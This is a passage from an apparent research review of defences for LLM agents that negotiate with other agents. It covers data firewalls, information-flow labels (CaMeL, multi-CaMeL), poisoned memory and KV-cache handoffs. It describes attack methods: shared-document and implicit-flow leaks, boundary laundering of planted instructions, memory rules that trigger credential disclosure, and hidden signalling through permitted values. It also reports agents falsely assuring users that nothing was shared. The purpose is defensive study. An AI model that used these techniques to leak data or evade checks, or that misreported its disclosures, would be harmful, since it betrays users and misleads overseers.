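The second component, the Data Abstraction Firewall, sits between the assistant and the user's stored data. When the assistant queries the store, the raw record goes first to a separate model, which also has a set of rules for the domain. It receives neither the query nor any part of the conversation. It applies the rules and passes the result to the assistant, which then writes to the company in ordinary language. The paper gives this example for a family holiday:

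| Stored record | What the assistant receives |
| --- | --- |
| Carlos Silva, 45, managing director at TechCorp; his wife, 42; children aged 16 and 12 | Two adults, one teenager and one child |
| A street address in Paris | Departing from the Paris area |
| Medical check-ups on 10 and 12 June | Not available on 10 and 12 June |
| A strawberry allergy; a need for wheelchair access | Both needs, without names |
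| A budget of €8,000; €3,000 recently spent on golf clubs | A budget of €8,000 |
| A passport number; a brother's telephone number | Nothing |

If the company asks for Carlos's job title, the assistant can't supply it, however good the pretext. This restriction also protects against oversharing when the other agent is honest.

The budget is poorly protected. The travel rules allow the exact amount, and the converter lets the company ask for it. A stricter rule might not help, because users often state the budget in the request, which goes straight to the assistant. In a house-buying example, the firewall reduces a budget of $450,000 to "mid-range", yet the assistant tells the seller's agent to stay within $400,000 to $450,000. A peer can also infer the limit from how the assistant bargains. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) proposes reducing this leak by adding calibrated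 randomness to the agent's offers, which limits how much the visible bargaining can depend on the secret.

Abdelnabi and colleagues filter the data before the assistant receives it because the peer may already have influenced anything the assistant writes. Other designs check the output, such as the one in *Capable but Careless* (2026), where a separate model redacts each draft before the agent sends it. Two output filters tested in *PiSAs* (2026) cut privacy violations from 24.8 per cent to about 6 per cent, but the completeness of the agent's work fell from 97.0 per cent to between 74.6 and 77.9 per cent.

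PrivacyChecker, one of those two filters, later failed under attack in a way that supports the case for filtering earlier. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real Gmail and Notion accounts that held invented data. A page shared by the attacker described the exchange as coordinating medical treatment, and PrivacyChecker used that wording when it approved the disclosure. The attack obtained 34.7 per cent of the sensitive items.

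However, isolation prevents the abstraction model from taking the assistant's current task into account, so it will release the strawberry allergy even if the assistant is only hiring a car. *Minim* (2026) instead scores each element of a web page for its sensitivity and its relevance to the current task, then keeps, abstracts or redacts it. It reduced the paper's leakage measure by 89.9 per cent compared with giving the agent everything, and released about 12 per cent of elements in full or abstracted form.

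### Learning the rules

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the rules for both firewalls from transcripts, refining the rules one conversation at a time. The transcripts came from two of the four invented users in each domain.

The converter's list came only from harmless conversations. If those conversations had included attacks, the model might have created a key for a full medical history because attackers kept asking for one. The abstraction rules came from both harmless and hostile conversations, which together show what a task needs and what attackers try to extract. Abdelnabi and colleagues sampled 21 privacy attacks and 17 manipulation attacks for this purpose.

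The resulting lists had 112 to 217 keys, depending on the domain. The abstraction rules were 54 lines long for insurance, 109 for travel and 203 for house buying. The researchers checked that few keys accepted free text, but did not correct the rules by hand.

A real service would need transcripts, perhaps from a supervised pilot or old customer-service records. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that such transcripts show what people did, which may differ from what they would approve of on reflection. An assistant that learned from careless users would treat their carelessness as normal.

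### Results on the benchmark

The main test used the 864 attacks in the ConVerse benchmark. With both firewalls, the success rate for GPT-5 in the travel domain fell from 88.51 to 7.77 per cent for privacy attacks and from 55.32 to 3.26 per cent for manipulation attacks, which the paper calls security attacks. The table gives success rates in per cent, without and with both firewalls. Gemini 2.5 Pro has results only for travel.

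| Model | Privacy, travel | Privacy, all domains | Manipulation, travel | Manipulation, all domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 88.51 → 7.77 | 84.68 → 10.20 | 55.32 → 3.26 | 60.39 → 3.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.77 → 7.25 | 72.89 → 16.77 | 4.35 → 1.10 | 10.66 → 4.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.56 → 8.08 | 37.91 → 10.18 | 18.95 → 1.15 | 23.87 → 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.16 → 9.18 | | 32.58 → 2.33 | |

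These improvements are large, though the paper slightly overstates them. It claims that privacy attacks fell by 80 to 90 per cent and manipulation attacks succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. Across all domains, however, privacy attacks fell by 77 per cent for Claude and 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and manipulation attacks on Claude succeeded 4.19 per cent of the time.

GPT-5 again judged the conversations, including its own. Each model also played the attacker in its own tests, so a low score may partly reflect a weak attacker. Neither problem is likely to explain a fall from 88 to 8 per cent, since the judge and the attacker were the same with and without the firewalls.

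More seriously, the judge checked for leaks but not for truth. In one transcript, a user pays €320 a month for insurance, but the abstraction model reports a range of €100 to €200. The assistant repeats this false range to an insurer, and the judge scores the answer 9 out of 10 for appropriateness. In another, a diving company asks about prescriptions. The user takes an antidepressant, but the assistant replies that the user has no special medical requirements that would affect the activity. The judge counts this as a success because nothing leaked. A safer reply would have been that the user would answer medical questions directly.

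The researchers also tested GPT-5 in the travel domain with one firewall removed:

| Firewalls in use | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Manipulation attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 88.51% | 55.32% |
| Abstraction only | 29.33% | 30.77% |
| Converter only | 20.67% | 1.09% |
| Both | 7.77% | 3.26% |

The converter protected privacy slightly better than the component designed to do so, though the difference is within the margin of error. With the converter alone, the assistant could read the user's full records, but most requests for them never reached it. Adding abstraction still cut the remaining privacy failures by more than half. The converter provided nearly all the protection against manipulation, and the small difference between 1.09 and 3.26 per cent could be due to chance.

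The firewalls' effect on task quality varied. In travel planning under privacy attacks, the share of required parts included in the finished plan rose from 83.12 to 96.24 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 95.17 to 98.21 per cent for Claude, but fell from 90.50 to 86.65 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's share hardly changed in travel but fell from 96.55 to 91.49 per cent across all domains, although the judge rated its plans more highly. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the firewalls help by removing irrelevant details and distracting pressure. But all these conversations included an attack, so they don't show how much the firewalls lower task quality when the peer is honest.

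The rules worked almost as well for the two travellers whose transcripts Claude had not seen. Privacy attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 9.09 per cent of the time for these travellers and 6.36 per cent for the other two, a difference within the margin of error. The gaps were similarly small for the other models. This is good evidence that the rules aren't tied to particular people, but the unseen travellers came from the same benchmark and faced the same style of attack.

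The researchers also derived two new rule sets, one from half of the original data and one from a quarter, and tried 12 privacy and 12 manipulation attacks on each. Each rule set stopped all but one of the attacks. That sample is too small to establish much, because a rule set that stopped all 12 attacks of one kind could still have a true failure rate above 20 per cent.

### The comparison with AirGapAgent

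Abdelnabi and colleagues also adapted AirGapAgent to the travel test. GPT-5 classified each item in the traveller's data as relevant or irrelevant, and the system passed or blocked the whole item. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3 per cent of the time against this system and 5.5 per cent of the time against the dual firewall. Where the task needed a coarse version of a fact, the rates were 76.2 and 23.8 per cent. Abstraction should help most in these cases, because a relevance filter has to pass the full detail.

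The overall comparison is biased towards the dual firewall, though, because it used the same two travellers whose transcripts had produced the firewall's rules. The dual firewall also had its converter, while the adapted AirGapAgent had no filter on incoming messages. It would be fairer to compare AirGapAgent with the abstraction firewall alone, which let 29.33 per cent of attacks succeed across all four travellers, still far below 67.3 per cent.

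The relevance check also used a broad task description that included activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance, even though the original AirGapAgent had protected much less data when the task was vague. The adapted version leaked even data unrelated to the task in 64.6 per cent of attacks, which a working relevance filter should mostly have prevented. One likely reason is that the stored documents mixed relevant and private facts, so passing on a useful document also passed on the private facts in it.

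### Whether manipulation still has a channel

Abdelnabi and colleagues write that the converter ensures that "manipulation has no channel through which to arrive". The benchmark's attackers don't fully test this claim. They adapted to the assistant's replies during a conversation, but the paper reports no attack designed to defeat the firewall.

The converter removes persuasive language. In the house-buying example, a seller's agent recommends a $485,000 house as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity with other buyers waiting. The assistant receives the price, size, type and location, notices that the price is over budget, and asks for something cheaper. Abdelnabi and colleagues examined all the remaining failures by hand and found no privacy failure in which manipulation had got past the checking program or broken the abstraction model's isolation.

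Most of the remaining privacy failures involved excess detail. For example, the assistant mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving when the benchmark allowed only "high-risk adventure activities". Other failures came from free text inside permitted fields. The insurance rules allowed the assistant to share a recent claim history, but the stored history named specific equipment and amounts, so sharing it disclosed those details too.

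Abdelnabi and colleagues reply that these failures are gaps in the learned rules, which human feedback could close, and that nobody bypassed the system. This is fair, but the user's details still reach the company. The gaps also arise because a model applies the abstraction rules to outgoing data and no program checks its output, as one does for incoming fields. For facts with a predictable form, such as ages and addresses, ordinary code could do the abstraction more reliably.

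In about three-quarters of the remaining manipulation failures, mostly in insurance, the attacker offered a real add-on in the correct format, and the assistant accepted it even though the user didn't need it. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that wanted and unwanted offers are both legitimate content, and that it is the assistant's job to choose between them. In the remaining quarter, the assistant made the mistake without being prompted by the attacker. For instance, it emailed holiday details to a manager when the user had asked it only to say that they were unavailable.

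Their reply about offers is reasonable, but they concede that a peer can still steer the assistant by choosing which true facts and valid offers to send. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) found a similar weakness in shopping agents that use the payment protocol AP2. Factual claims in a merchant's product description led agents to choose a more expensive product, even when they ran on models that resisted planted instructions.

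A peer can also send false values of the right type, such as an invented price or star rating. Abdelnabi and colleagues exclude this from their threat model and acknowledge that the firewall may make it worse, because a bare false offer gives the assistant fewer reasons for suspicion than one with a sales pitch. They reply that an assistant could use those clues only if it were sceptical enough not to be persuaded by the pitch. They also argue that false offers are an old kind of fraud, which marketplaces control through booking confirmations, reputation and legal liability. They suggest checking figures against trusted sources or flagging implausible ones, such as €30 a night for a five-star hotel in central Paris. These measures are sensible where they exist, but Abdelnabi and colleagues note that future networks of agents may lack such institutions.

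Fixed fields can carry hidden signals as well. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a strict format blocks signals hidden in optional fields or alternative spellings. An agent can still send a hidden message by choosing among permitted values, unless further controls restrict that choice.

The assistant can also leak information through its actions. *AgentTell* (2026) found that agents that use web browsers reveal secrets through what they open or select. In one case, an agent opened the guide for Premium subscribers, which revealed the user's plan to the website, and then assured the user that it had not shared the plan's name. Agents gave explicit assurances of this kind in 34.5 per cent of the 4,663 sessions that leaked. The abstraction firewall helps only if it withholds the secret from the assistant, because neither firewall checks what the assistant's actions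 reveal.

Coarse facts can also identify someone when combined. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that their firewall doesn't calculate this risk, but argue that abstracting a field reveals less than passing it whole. However, abstracting a field still reveals more than blocking it.

### Fixed fields and open-ended work

The converter is best suited to tasks such as booking travel, where the useful facts fit into a list. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that writing code or solving open-ended problems together would need many more free-text fields. If one agent sends another a proposed fix for a program, replacing the text with "code_1" would make the message safe but would also remove the fix. The abstraction firewall adapts more easily because it depends on the user's data, not on the form of the conversation.

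Existing protocols can carry fixed fields. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) reviewed nine of them and found that the agent-to-agent protocols support both plain text and structured messages. But it found a trend towards flexible formats and a widespread lack of privacy safeguards and policy enforcement. The organisations that deploy the agents would therefore have to supply a closed list of keys themselves.

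*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a more general version of the same idea. One agent reads untrusted data, and another chooses the actions. The first may send the second only certain types of data, such as numbers, never free text. This design doesn't require a full vocabulary for each domain, but it still can't handle tasks in which the second agent needs to read the text itself.

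Other firewalls keep the text and try to clean it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) uses one model to minimise what an agent sends to its tools and another to remove planted instructions from what the tools return. The second model preserves the original format, so it can handle open-ended material. However, it must recognise the attack in text that the attacker wrote, a task the converter was designed to avoid.

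Shim and colleagues have tested the converter in less structured work. They used 105 scenarios in which an assistant running DeepSeek-V3.2 holds private information, such as a diagnosis, and somebody tries to obtain it. With the converter alone, older attacks based on urgency and false consent obtained about 19 per cent of the sensitive items. Three new attacks obtained between 54.2 and 63.9 per cent:

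- In the first, the attacker invites the assistant to complete its section of a shared document, so that the disclosure looks like ordinary teamwork (62.2 per cent).
- The second asks the assistant to clean up a list of true and invented facts, and the entries it keeps show which are true (54.2 per cent). This is an implicit flow, like those Denning described.
- The third makes the request through one channel and collects the answer through another (63.9 per cent).

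The assistant also completed only 25.1 per cent of harmless tasks, the lowest score of the six defences tested. This is the best available evidence of how much the converter hinders harmless tasks when the other agent is honest, but it is weak evidence about travel bookings. The scenarios lie outside the domains the converter was designed for, and the test left out the abstraction firewall. Shim and colleagues also attribute the poor score to checking outputs, whereas the original converter filters incoming messages, so their version may differ from it. Their attacks do reveal a gap, because a message filter does not protect against a shared document unless it also converts what the assistant reads there.

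The researchers' own design, FlowSeal, makes its final check just before data leaves. A program outside the assistant's model intercepts every attempt to write or share something and compares the destination with the owner of any protected records involved. If the program doesn't recognise the destination, a separate model compares the proposed text with those records, without seeing the conversation. FlowSeal limited leakage to between 0 and 3.3 per cent across eight attacks, and the assistant completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks. When the researchers removed the interceptor but kept the privacy instructions, leakage in the shared-document attack rose from 0.5 to 28.4 per cent.

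FlowSeal can be too restrictive. When the person concerned was willing to consent, the assistant released only 32.7 per cent of the requested records under FlowSeal, compared with 85.6 per cent under the converter, mainly because it asked for consent less often. FlowSeal can also fail to detect paraphrased secrets, and its threat model excludes prompt injection.

A check of this kind works only on the routes it covers. *GapLeak* (2026) criticises AirGapAgent and similar designs for narrowing what an agent is authorised to use while leaving more sensitive sources within its reach. For example, a web agent given a profile that leaves out the user's full address may still be able to open the account page that shows it. *GapLeak* found that instructing the agent to use only necessary data reduced unauthorised disclosures only partly and made it complete fewer tasks. Adding a check when the agent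 submits data to a website removed most of these disclosures without further reducing the number of tasks completed.

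## Labels that follow data through agents and shared memory

A check on outgoing data works better if it takes into account where the data came from. FlowSeal can miss a paraphrased secret because it partly relies on comparing texts. Information-flow labels make that comparison unnecessary, since a reworded diagnosis keeps its medical label.

Agent systems use secrecy labels, which record who may read an item, and trust labels, which record whether the item may influence the agent's actions. A value computed from several inputs takes the strictest label of each kind. Because a language model's output takes the labels of its whole context, the systems below keep most data away from the model that chooses actions.

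### Planning without reading the data

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known such system, CaMeL, in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. Suppose the traveller asks the assistant to email her hotel confirmation to her sister.

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short Python program. The program searches the mailbox, extracts the confirmation, looks up the sister's address and sends the email. The planner never sees the mailbox.
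2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores each result as a variable and records where the result came from and who may read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts the confirmation from the email. Its output inherits the email's labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the call's inputs against a security policy, and stops the call if the policy forbids it.

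An instruction planted in the mailbox can't add a step, because the planner has already written the program, but it can still corrupt what the quarantined model extracts. For example, if the program took the sister's address from an email, the planted text could substitute another address. The policy check covers this case by blocking private data from being sent to anyone who isn't authorised to read it. CaMeL calls its labels "capabilities", but they are tags on data, not tokens of authority like Hardy's.

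FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), tracks labels as the agent runs and hides selected information from the planner. A result that the planner hasn't read can't influence its next choice, so the result's label doesn't have to restrict that choice. FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, which covers data that a step copies or computes with, but not implicit flows.

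Researchers tested CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, banking, Slack and travel. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The FIDES paper describes that system's loss of utility as modest. Measurements from 2026 suggest that CaMeL can lose considerably more utility when several agents share the work.

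### How labels get lost between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether agents that each run CaMeL are also safe together. In the system they built, an orchestrator receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to a database agent and a notification agent, which can send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The database held a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

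The orchestrator's planner and the database agent's planner never received the planted text, and their programs stayed the same. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats its caller's message as the user's request, so its planner processed the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another.

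They also prove that the problem is general. Their proof covers any system with at least two agents, in which each agent treats its caller as its user and at least one tool returns untrusted data. If the agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's result on to another, some user request will let untrusted data shape another agent's plan. The proof does not show that such requests are common.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planner reads the message but not the variables, which its program can still use. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. Labels travel with the variables, so the receiving agent can apply the same policy as the sender. In the Slack example, the notification agent's planner would read only an instruction to send the provided content to Julie.

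To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialist agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
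| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL in each agent, nine of the 4,745 attacks succeeded, all through boundary laundering. The attacks rarely exploited this flaw, probably because they were not written to do so. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without an added defense, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may reflect the weakness of the benchmark's attacks more than any immunity to stronger ones.

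More importantly, they ran every test without security policies. The zeros in the last column show that no attacker changed an agent's plan, but not whether the secrecy labels would have stopped a leak within a valid plan.

The researchers measured the loss in performance on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four agents. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively. This is partly because the planner must write code to process a result it hasn't seen. The researchers had to add a full description of every tool's output format before the agents performed reasonably well.

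### When a peer has good reason to change the plan

CaMeL suits tasks whose steps can be planned from the user's request alone, such as emailing a confirmation to a sister. But when an agent plans a trip with a travel company, each step depends on the company's last answer. Abdelnabi and colleagues object that both CaMeL and FIDES assume the agent's actions can be determined in advance from trusted sources. In an open conversation, the agent also has to take direction from the other agent.

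Suppose the assistant's program asks for a Berlin hotel from 15 to 18 March. The company replies that the hotel is full on the 17th, but one in Potsdam has rooms and there is a direct train. A sensible assistant would look up the train times. The program has no such step, and the planner can't add one because it can't read the reply.

The program could stop and ask the user, which is safe but leaves the user to do much of the negotiating. Alternatively, the planner could write branches in advance for the likely replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the remaining danger branch steering. The company can't add a branch, but it can trigger the one it prefers, for instance by falsely claiming that the cheap rooms are gone. Finally, the planner could read the reply and write a new plan. It could then follow up the Potsdam offer, but it could also follow an instruction planted in the reply, and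 only the policy checks on tool calls would still protect the user.

A compromise would be to pass the reply through the Language Converter Firewall before the planner sees it. The planner would then revise its plan using fields such as "available: no" and "alternative city: Potsdam". The company could still influence the plan with false or selective values, though not with free text.

Multi-CaMeL also assumes that each agent answers to a single parent. A travel company's agent doesn't answer to the traveller, and the company doesn't have to run the same interpreter. If the traveller's assistant sends labelled data to that agent, it can't rely on the label unless attestation shows that the receiving software enforces it.

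### One label for a session or one for each item

Labels have to last longer when an agent saves what it learns. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose an operating system for agents that labels each memory separately. They illustrate the reason with a session that contains a user preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. In the travel case, the items might look like this:

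| Item | Label | May the hotel receive it? | May it decide a payment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The traveller likes quiet rooms | Public, trusted | Yes | Yes |
| A clinic's email with her treatment times | Secret, trusted | No | Yes |
| A web review that says the hotel's lift is broken | Public, untrusted | Yes | No |
| The whole session, with labels merged | Secret, untrusted | No | No |

If all three items share one merged label, the assistant can't tell the hotel anything, even that a quiet room is preferred, because the clinic's email is secret. It also can't pay for anything, because the review is untrusted. If each item has its own label, the assistant can still use the room preference, and the email and the review carry only their own restrictions. A note that combines the treatment times with the broken lift would still be both secret and untrusted.

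AgentKernel divides a conversation into segments of known origin and extracts possible memories from it. It then works out which segments support each memory and looks for the least restrictive label under which the memory is still valid. A memory may have more than one such label. If a private email and a public web page both give a hotel's check-in time, the system could store that fact as secret and trusted or as public and untrusted. It would keep both labels because neither is stricter overall.

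The weak step is working out which segments support a memory. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between segments, so that a memory gets too weak a label. A merged label avoids this mistake. A memory can also get too weak a label without an attacker. Suppose the traveller mentions that she likes a certain district, and the assistant saves the remark only because her clinic is there. The remark comes from a public message, but the decision to save it depends on a secret. This is another implicit flow, which a search for supporting text would miss.

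Memories in AgentKernel are private by default. An owner can share one with named agents or within a workspace for a particular task, and a person can approve an export. The system never shares highly sensitive memories automatically. When agents from two organisations connect, their session gets at most the permissions that both agents hold. AgentKernel also marks retrieved memories as data that must not act as instructions. David C's argument applies here too, because a language model has no separate channel that would enforce the mark.

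All of this is still a design, and Zou and colleagues have yet to measure its speed or its resistance to attack under realistic conditions. They also rated six existing systems from public documentation and code, and found that only OpenFang tracked labels in memory, and only partly. OpenFang's controls cover the agents it hosts, but it can't inspect the memory and tools of a peer that connects from outside.

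### Memory that is already poisoned

An agent without trust labels may treat everything in its memory as equally reliable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this danger in *AgentCanary* with 104 tasks. Each task starts with a malicious rule already in the agent's memory, tied to a plausible phrase such as a reference to the user's standard testing procedure. The user then makes an ordinary request that includes the phrase. An agent that follows the rule might disclose a credential or disable a security plug-in.

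The agents used working tools inside isolated containers. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the full record of each run, including changes to files and network connections, and scored the outcome's safety from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or less counted as unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe outcomes | Runs in which the agent recognised the danger | Legitimate tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 87.5% | 84.6% |
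| Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 62.5% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.6% | 51.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.5% | 51.9% | 77.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 39.1% | 26.1% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.3% | 46.2% | 72.1% |
| GLM-5 | 43.5% | 30.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 45.2% | 38.5% | 70.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 59.6% | 19.2% | 47.1% |
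| GLM-4.7-Flash | 67.3% | 7.7% | 43.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was both the judge and the best performer. Li and colleagues chose it as the judge because its verdicts were the most stable and the closest to human ones in a small pilot, but a second judge would make its lead more convincing. The failure rates for GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro may rest on small samples, because no whole number of failures out of 104 gives those rates. They would fit 23 tasks each for GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5, and 20 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

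The average rate of unsafe outcomes was 42 per cent for poisoned memory and 9 per cent for instructions planted in outside content such as web pages and emails. Part of the gap may come from the trigger phrases. An agent is usually right to follow a stored procedure when its user mentions it, and these requests seemed to mention one. If a trust label recorded that a stored rule came from a web page, a policy could stop the rule from triggering an action. *AgentCanary* did not test such labels.

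The memory test also skips the planting stage, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could get a rule into the store. Another part of *AgentCanary* includes that stage, with 77 attacks that plant a harmful memory or tool in one session and use it in a later one. On average, 51 per cent of these attacks ended unsafely, and even Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 24.7 per cent. But in those tests the attacker could speak to the agent as its user. Both tests concern a single agent's memory, not a shared store like those that MINJA attacked.

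### Why a write should never widen an item's audience

Shared memory can leak secrets without any attack, as *AgentLeak* found in nearly half its runs. Access limits on the original records are not enough if an agent can read a restricted item and save a summary that everybody can see. A new item y, made from items x₁ to xₙ, should therefore satisfy

audience(y) ⊆ audience(x₁) ∩ … ∩ audience(xₙ).

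Only someone who may read every source may read the result. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, lists a similar rule, called scope non-expansion, among five that such systems should preserve.

Suppose the assistant, the airline and the hotel may read a note about the traveller's diet, while only the assistant and the travel company may read her budget. A summary that uses both notes should be visible only to the assistant. If it took the shared store's default audience instead, the hotel would learn the budget without anyone deciding to reveal it. Any agent with permission to write could then declassify whatever it could read. An item that gained one reader with each copy would also eventually reach everyone.

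Boundary laundering breaks the corresponding rule for trust. The orchestrator had no authority to raise the trust level of the database text, but it did so by pasting the text into another agent's instructions.

Audiences can only shrink under the audience rule, so after many summaries a store may fill up with items that hardly anyone can read. The owner needs a separate way to release information, such as delimited release. The store should also record audiences as lists of names, because a company that joins later can read all earlier items labelled "all members".

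### Deletion after a peer has made a summary

*GateMem*, the shared-memory benchmark on which current agents fell well short, tests both role limits and deletion. Deletion is hard partly because, as Ding and colleagues warn, a deleted record can survive in data derived from it.

For example, a traveller records in a shared store that she uses a wheelchair. The hotel's agent reads this and writes a note asking for a ground-floor room with a wide door and a taxi with a ramp. The traveller then deletes her record. A search for the record finds nothing, but anyone who reads the hotel's note can infer that she uses a wheelchair.

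To find the note, the store needs a link from every derived item back to its sources. It can then delete the note, which loses the booking details, or write a new one from the remaining sources. It must do the same for any later summary based on the note. The links must remain after the deletion without preserving the secret, so they should identify records by random numbers. A hash of a short fact would be unsafe, because someone could hash likely facts until one matched. Rewriting can also reveal the secret to a reader who kept the old note and compares it with the new one.

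None of this affects copies on the hotel's machines. The traveller can ask the hotel to delete them, but she can't check that it has. Attestation could show that the hotel's agent now runs software that carries out deletion requests, but it couldn't show that nobody copied the note earlier. The agent may also have already acted on the information, for example by sending the request to a taxi firm.

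Research offers limited help so far. Ding and colleagues found that the 435 works they examined focus more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it, repairing it or giving it up. The traveller is better protected if the assistant makes a fact more general before anyone else can read it.

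## How models share internal state, and what can be read back from it

A firewall or label can act on a fact because it can locate the fact in a message or variable. In a latent handoff, the sender instead passes on numbers that its model computed while reading, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which facts they contain.

### Attention and the KV cache

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer it computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then mixes their values in proportion to the match. As Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, set out, the weight that token i gives to token j is

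wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ·kₜ/√d),

where q is a query, k is a key, d is the length of each vector, and the sum runs over tokens 1 to i. Suppose there are three tokens and the scaled matches are 2, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so about 79 per cent of the mixture comes from the first token's value and just under 11 per cent from each of the others.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so software saves them in the KV cache for reuse. To generate the next token, the model computes keys and values for one new token and takes the rest from the cache.

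A second computer that runs the same model and receives the cache can continue as the first would have, without the original text. Besides the cache, it needs only one new token to supply a query.

Normally the second model must also have the same weights. *KVMARK* points out that models with the same architecture produce caches whose dimensions fit each other's attention layers. But if the models were trained separately, the numbers in a cache will not mean the same thing in both.

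### The size of a cache

A cache takes up

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per value.

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. A head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and each stored number takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision. That gives 131,072 bytes per token, so 1,000 tokens take about 131 MB, while the same passage as text takes a few kilobytes.

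Sending 131 MB takes about a second over a one-gigabit connection and about a hundredth of a second over a 100-gigabit link in a data centre. This favours handoffs between machines in the same building. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) measured about 279 MB of cache per problem in one test of cooperating agents with the small model Qwen3-4B.

### Handing a cache to another agent

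*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which a team of agents runs on one model and exchanges no text until the final answer.

1. An agent reads the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of choosing a word, it takes the last layer's output vector, adjusts it with a fixed matrix so that it resembles an ordinary input, and feeds it back in. It repeats this up to 80 times. The resulting vectors are called latent thoughts.
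3. The agent passes on its cache from every layer, which covers both what it read and its latent thoughts.
4. The next agent places this cache in front of its own and continues. Only the last agent writes words.

LatentMAS was tested on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. On average, it was 2.8 per cent more accurate than a text-based team when the agents worked in a chain, and 4.6 per cent more accurate when several specialists reported to a summariser. It was also 4 to 4.3 times faster. The often-quoted accuracy gain of 14.6 per cent is relative to a single model.

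LatentMAS's gain in speed is more convincing than its gain in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a team of Qwen3-8B agents took 1,739 seconds per run when exchanging text and 543 with LatentMAS, while accuracy rose only from 92.3 to 93.8 per cent. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 89.8 to 88.2 per cent. Zou and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how models represent concepts, that a latent thought can be hundreds of times more expressive than a token, but this has not yet produced a comparable gain in correct answers.

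In cache-to-cache transfer, the sender and receiver keep separate caches. According to Liu, each layer of the sender feeds the corresponding layer of the receiver, and a small trained network called a fuser combines the sender's cache with the receiver's own. Liu reports that the method significantly improves accuracy on multi-agent benchmarks. Its drawbacks are that it requires training the fuser and sending an entire cache, which is a lot of data.

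A mapper can translate the cache between models with different weights. Its developers run both models on the same sample texts and fit the mapper so that the translated cache resembles the one the receiver would have computed. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites a mapper from NVIDIA for models of different sizes within one family. It retained 73 to 98 per cent of the receiver's accuracy and cut prompt-processing time by a factor of 2.7 to 25.

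### Why a cache can carry facts the sender never states

Suppose the travel assistant reads a medical record and then asks the company for a step-free room. If the assistant sends the request as text, the company receives one sentence. Sending its whole cache instead would also give the company the keys and values for every token of the record.

Deleting the record's entries would not be enough. In the first layer, a token's value vector depends only on that token, but in deeper layers it also depends on what the token attended to in earlier layers. The entries for "step-free room" can therefore contain traces of the diagnosis that prompted the request. Latent thoughts may also contain options that the assistant considered but never mentioned.

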